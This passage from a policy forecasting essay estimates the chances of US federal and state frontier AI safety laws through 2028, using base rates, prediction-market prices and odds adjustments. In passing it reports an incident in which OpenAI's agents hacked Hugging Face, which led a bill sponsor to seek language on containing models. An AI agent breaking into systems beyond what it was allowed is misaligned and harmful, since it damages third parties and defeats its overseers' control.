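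Markets on a federal AI law gave much higher probabilities than the 2.6 percent base rate:

- Kalshi stood at 32 percent in mid-March 2026, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*.
- Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* stood at 28 percent in mid-May. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows it at 23 percent on 18 May, after a fall of 7 points in a day.
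- Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent on 26 July, with 820 forecasters.

These numbers do not show that traders expected something like the FRONTIER Act. The Kalshi and Polymarket rules count restrictions, such as a ban on creating certain models or using them for certain purposes, so a narrow law on chatbots might qualify while a law that only required safety reports might not. Metaculus also counts executive orders, which need no vote in Congress. Trading was thin too. Orrery listed a volume of $151.51 beside Polymarket's 7-point fall, so a single small trader may have moved the price.

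If none of these events happens by the end of 2026, Kalshi's 32 percent will score 0.10, the Metaculus forecast 0.04, and the base rate below 0.001. These scores would favour the base rate only weakly, because an event with a 20 or 30 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

Betting with real money seems to improve accuracy. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported that Manifold is calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time, but is less accurate than real-money markets on the same questions. This limits forecasts of preemption, for which only small Manifold markets are available. The probability in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in March 2026.

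### Whether AI breaks the old pattern

The main reason to distrust the old rates is that Nay's data end in 2015 and AI has changed far faster than most subjects Congress legislates on. A senator who sees no urgency now may have to respond to a serious incident within six months. Within weeks of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, for instance, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors asked for new language on containing models.

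The states also provide direct evidence of change. None had a frontier safety law before September 2025, and three had one ten months later. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026 he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The bill's author cited new evidence that AI systems "pose real threats to humanity".

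Developers' requests for regulation could matter even more than the incidents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that federal action is most likely when supporters of regulation can compromise with an industry that fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. The best moment seems to be after conflicting state laws start to accumulate but before they become entrenched. Late 2026 fits that description reasonably well, because New York's and Illinois's requirements are about to take effect, Massachusetts has considered stricter ones, and OpenAI has complained of "policy creep".

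AI safety bills may fare no better than past technology bills, because online safety bills had many of the same advantages. The Honest Ads Act followed a scandal over Russian advertising, and Facebook said it supported the bill. KOSA followed Haugen's disclosures and won 91 votes in the Senate. Public anger helped put both subjects on the agenda, but it did not make House or Senate leaders accept the text.

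A company that asks for "regulation" also may not support the bill in front of Congress. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ on who can stop a dangerous model, and AI companies disagree about audits. If developers support different bills, they can all sincerely call for a law without any bill passing. The White House Accord gives Congress another reason to wait.

The speed of AI development may make legislating harder. Each new capability or incident gives members a reason to rewrite a bill, and a threshold based on computing power can look outdated before the bill reaches the floor. The 11 committee approvals that Saxena counted suggest that Congress is willing to start the process, but more activity in committee has not yet led to a higher passage rate.

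The evidence for a break from past passage rates is good in the states and weak in Congress. A federal forecast should take AI's pace into account, but leaders in both chambers and a president would still need to agree on one text.

### A federal law before 3 January 2027

These estimates are as of 5 December 2026. A "frontier AI safety law" here means a statute that gives developers enforceable duties to disclose or manage catastrophic risks, whether it passes alone or as part of another bill. The adjustments are judgments, shown so that readers can replace any that seem wrong.

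The estimate starts from the 2.6 percent passage rate for federal AI bills. Doubling it to about 5 percent seems reasonable, since several bills could supply the text. Multiplying it by the number of bills would give too high an estimate, because the same leaders can stop all of them.

The short time left justifies a much larger reduction. The FRONTIER Act has no known committee vote, and bills that are about to become law have usually moved further by December. Its realistic route is to be attached to a must-pass bill, and negotiators would have to settle the dispute over state laws within weeks. Dividing the estimate by five gives 1 percent, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 percent.

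Senator John Kennedy was also pessimistic. In September he said that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and "likely" impossible in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He was explaining why he would seek unanimous consent for his own, narrower bill on an AI kill switch, so he had some reason to stress how hard the alternatives were. Still, the higher market prices from spring and summer are poor evidence against his forecast, because they covered more kinds of law and allowed more time.

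### A federal law by the end of 2028

This question covers nearly all of the next Congress. Sponsors can try repeatedly in that time, so the passage rate for a single bill understates the chance that at least one passes. If five proposals each had an independent 2.6 percent chance, the chance that at least one passes would be 12 percent. Their chances are not independent, so 12 percent is somewhat high.

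Baumgartner and Berry's study of lobbying provides another starting point. It found that policy changed on about four in ten issues within four years, or about 22 percent in two years at a steady rate. But the study counted many kinds of change, and new duties for a powerful industry are probably harder to enact than the average change. The calculation below therefore starts at 12 percent and uses 22 percent as the upper end of the range.

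The adjustments use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 12 percent corresponds to odds of 0.136. Multiplying odds keeps the resulting probability below 100 percent however many favourable factors there are.

| Step | Multiply odds by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five proposals at the federal AI rate | – | 12% |
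| Bipartisan sponsors, state laws to copy and some company support | 2 | 21% |
| Industry's wish to avoid more state laws | 1.5 | 29% |
| AI's pace, recent incidents and public pressure | 2 | 45% |
| Divided government and the dispute over preemption | 0.5 | 29% |

The factors overlap, since an incident can also lead a company to ask for regulation, and counting the same cause twice would make the estimate too high. Without the third adjustment, for pace and incidents, the estimate is 17 percent. Starting at 22 percent and keeping every adjustment gives 46 percent. A range of about 15 to 45 percent therefore seems fair, with a central estimate of 30 percent.

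As a rough comparison, Metaculus forecasters in September 2025 gave a 35 percent chance that the United States would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. The question counted regulations and executive orders as well as legislation, which should raise the probability, but the forecast predates the Hugging Face hack, the FRONTIER Act and the 2026 election.

A committee markup of a frontier bill in 2027 would justify a higher estimate, especially if members of both parties voted for the same clause on state laws. A large majority in one chamber would be less informative than it looks, since KOSA won 91 votes in the Senate and still did not become law. If neither commerce committee has held a markup by the end of 2027, the estimate should fall to the bottom of the range or below, because 2028 is an election year and will have less floor time.

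### Further state laws in 2027

California, New York and Illinois enacted general safety duties for frontier developers in two years, an average of 1.5 states a year. If states passed such laws at random at that rate, there would be a 78 percent chance of at least one more state passing one in 2027 and a 44 percent chance of two or more doing so. Counting Connecticut's whistleblower law raises the average to two states a year and the chances to 86 and 59 percent.

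Passing a state AI safety bill has become easier in some ways since those laws passed. Sponsors can copy three tested texts, and large developers will already be complying with them. Massachusetts and Michigan had stronger bills pending when last reported, and their sponsors can try again if those bills fail in 2026. But some of the Democratic states most interested in frontier safety have already acted, and Republican states that take up the subject may meet the same White House opposition that Utah reportedly did. A federal preemption law could also block further state laws, though by the estimates above, one that replaces state rules with federal safety duties is unlikely to pass early in 2027.

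These considerations roughly cancel out. The chance that at least one new state enacts general frontier safety duties in 2027 is about 70 to 90 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about 35 to 60 percent. The chance of any further state legislation on frontier safety, including amendments in the three states that already have laws, is probably above 90 percent. California, for example, could widen SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.
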